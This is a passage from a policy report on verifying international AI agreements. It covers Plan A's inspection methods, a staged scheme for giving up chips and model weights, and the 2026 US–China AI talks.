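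The drafters acknowledge that their agreement would also give up the American lead in AI, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. On the last point, they reply that without an agreement, a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

### Plan A and its critics

Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, goes further in controlling inference. Data centres keep running, and companies keep building more of them, but monitored sites may run only approved weights. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

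Plan A enforces this with network taps, memory wipes and recomputation (rerunning the approved model on a sample of questions to check its answers). After each wipe, the site reloads the approved weights through the tapped cables.

The methods depend on each other. Taps don't show what the chips do between receiving a question and answering it. Recomputation confirms that the answers came from the approved model, but the chips might also be training a secret model when they would otherwise be idle. That training requires storing the half-trained weights from one day to the next, and a wipe destroys them.

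Recomputation doesn't have to take much computing power. If checkers redo one answer in 100,000, a giver that needs to falsify a million answers has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected. Wiping is less mature, since nobody has yet wiped a working data centre while a hostile owner tried to prevent it.

Some critics think that controlling data centres is not enough, because as long as researchers can publish freely, someone may find an algorithm that makes modest hardware dangerous. They would restrict the spread of research, require security clearances for AI researchers, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Past progress offers some support for their concern. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years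 of ordinary progress.

Plan A replies that its proposal does slow research on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI system is safe. The two governments might also distrust each other. If they shared a very efficient algorithm that nobody else knew, each could secretly run it on a few hidden chips and would know that the other could too. One critic answers that keeping the algorithm from everyone else would still gain time. Others doubt that small projects will find such an algorithm, because most advances in algorithms depend on large-scale computing. One of them estimates that about 90% do.

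Open publication gives better methods to any cluster the giver has hidden, but it also lets the verifier work out how many missing chips would now be dangerous. If the giver's own researchers were making the discoveries, the verifier could only guess at that number.

One person who spent months working on Plan A would reverse its emphasis and restrict the supply of chips heavily and algorithms less. That person thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many scenarios. By rough arithmetic, stopping either kind of growth would have a similar effect. On the figures in earlier sections, the world's stock of chips grows about 2.3-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so together they multiply what developers can do by about seven. That yearly factor would fall to 3 if the stock of chips stopped growing, or to 2.3 if algorithms stopped improving.

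In theory, stopping work on algorithms slows AI progress slightly more than restricting chips does. But chips are easier to verify because inspectors can count them, unlike ideas. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a chip shortage would slow work on algorithms too. And if the agreement collapsed, there would be fewer data centres for either side to seize. The best argument for Plan A's original emphasis is that a hidden cluster benefits from every new algorithm but gains nothing from a new data centre under inspection. This argument is stronger when the verifier has less trust in its chip count. If the count is good, restricting chips seems the better choice.

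Plan A also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would halt AI development for much longer. One author says Plan S might be better.

The MIRI draft and Plan A both bind the United States and China, and neither describes a leader giving up its lead while its rival gives up nothing. This difference affects enforcement as well as fairness. In a mutual deal, each side can respond to cheating by restarting its own data centres, but a leader that has crushed its chips has lost that option. It needs a substitute for that threat, and the most practical candidate is to hold some of its chips in a third country, which would return them if the rival broke its side of the bargain.

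### Weights first, chips first, or both in stages

The Baruch Plan failed partly over who would go first, and an offer to give up AI could easily fail the same way.

Deleting the weights first is quick and fairly safe for the giver. It can serve its customers with an open-weight model in the meantime, and it can retrain within months if the rival gives nothing in return. The rival takes the larger risk because it might relax in response to a deletion it can't check. Before moving to the next step, it would want evidence that the giver isn't training a replacement. Only inspectors who can see what the declared chips are doing could provide that evidence, so deleting the weights first makes sense only if they are already in place.

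Starting with the chips gives the rival something it can count, but it exposes the giver. If the rival breaks its promises halfway through, the giver can't recover the destroyed chips, and the model it kept is getting older. At 50,000 chips a day, destroying 20 million would take 400 days. That is probably longer than the lead would last, since MIRI's drafters estimated that the United States would keep its lead for about six months if it paused alone. The rival's main risk is that the giver has hidden some chips and is running its newest model on them just when that model is most valuable, so at each stage the rival needs to see that the chip count still balances.

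Matched stages reduce what either side can lose at once. The rival has to put something into each stage, such as freezing its own purchases of chips, pulling back forces, lifting sanctions or opening its own sites. One possible sequence is:

| Stage | What the giver does | What the giver risks | What the verifier risks | Evidence that should trigger the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and freeze | Lists its chips and weight files, stops large training runs and purchases, admits inspectors | The rival learns which buildings to sabotage | The giver moves chips before inspectors arrive | Declared chips match sales records to within an agreed number of H100-equivalents |
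| Guard the weights | Moves its models to a few sites with taps, searches and cameras | Slower service and leaked secrets | A copy left before the guards came | The giver has accounted for every listed file, and no large transfer remains unexplained |
| Scrap the surplus | Destroys or sends abroad a tenth of its chips at a time | The rival stops delivering its part | Dummies or broken chips in the pile | Serial numbers match, samples pass a test, and the rival has completed its own step |
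| Fall behind | Goes below the rival's number of chips | The rival overtakes it and then makes demands | Hidden chips become a large part of what the giver has left | Surprise inspections at sites of the verifier's choosing find nothing |
| Delete the weights | Wipes the guarded sites and shreds the drives | It loses its quickest way back | A hidden copy | Proofs of erasure from every listed machine, followed by lasting control of chip sales |

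The giver's risk rises sharply once it falls behind the rival. Suppose the rival has 10 million H100-equivalents and the giver scraps 2 million a month. If the rival has stopped buying chips, the two are level after five months. If the rival's stock keeps growing at the world rate, they are level after about three and a half. Until then, the giver is giving up only part of its surplus and could stop while still ahead. After that, it depends on the rival's good behaviour. The rival's most valuable commitments, starting with the freeze on its own chips, therefore have to be working before the giver loses its lead.

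In this sequence, custody of the weights begins early and deletion comes last. While the giver still has millions of chips, deleting its model gains the rival only a few months. Once the chips are gone, deleting it removes the best model the giver could run on any chips it had hidden. Waiting also lets an honest giver recover its model while the rival might still default. If the rival most fears a single cyberattack or a biological weapon, the parties can take the dangerous model out of service at the second stage, encrypt it, and split the key until the model is deleted.

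The agreement also has to specify who decides that a stage is complete. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must agree by consensus on every new measure and on challenge inspections, so either member could stop the process by doing nothing. The one exception is that the head of the draft's technical body can change the limits immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. It might be worth giving a staged relinquishment a similar default, with the next stage starting after thirty days unless one side presents specific evidence against it.

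Inspectors will almost certainly find some undeclared chips, if only because someone forgot to list them. The agreement should specify in advance how to handle these. One sensible rule is that chips the giver reports itself count as a correction and go into the next batch for destruction, while chips that inspectors find first pause the schedule until the giver has explained them. Without such a rule, an honest giver that discovered a mistake would be tempted to hide it.

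### The US–China talks

The United States and China are the countries most likely to make or receive such an offer, and in 2026 their leaders began talking about AI regularly. Their presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Just before the September meeting, Donald Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

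The Washington summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

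American officials quickly set limits on where this could lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Allowing international inspectors into American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.

By November the agenda had grown a little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*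 (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because the same weights on the same chips can be used to advise a general or to make the general's decisions.

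Neither the United States nor China is offering to give up chips or weights. Chips come up only because the United States wants to keep them from China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The dispute over these controls remained unresolved after the summit, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of the announcements mentions weights. Bessent described keeping the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is close to the opposite of offering to give it up.

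The talks could still support some early steps. The MIRI draft proposes building up to a full agreement through transparency and confidence-building measures, and an incident channel is a modest example. The two governments could use it to announce very large training runs or to lodge fingerprints of new models with a body that both accept. Meetings about testing would let their technical staff get to know each other before they have to count the other side's chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the business left for that meeting seems to be mainly tariffs.

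Anyone drafting an offer for these talks should be careful with the term "super intelligence." The White House uses it for AI in general and says that both sides agreed to it. The Chinese government's text uses "AI" throughout, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In MIRI's draft, superintelligence means only a system that could destroy humanity. A promise to give up "super intelligence" could therefore cover every chatbot in the country or no existing system. An offer that specifies numbers of chips and lists weight files would be much harder to misunderstand.

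Waiting also makes China's chips harder to count. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. As more of China's chips come from Chinese factories, foreign sales records will cover less of its stock, and a verifier will have to rely more on records that the Chinese government controls.
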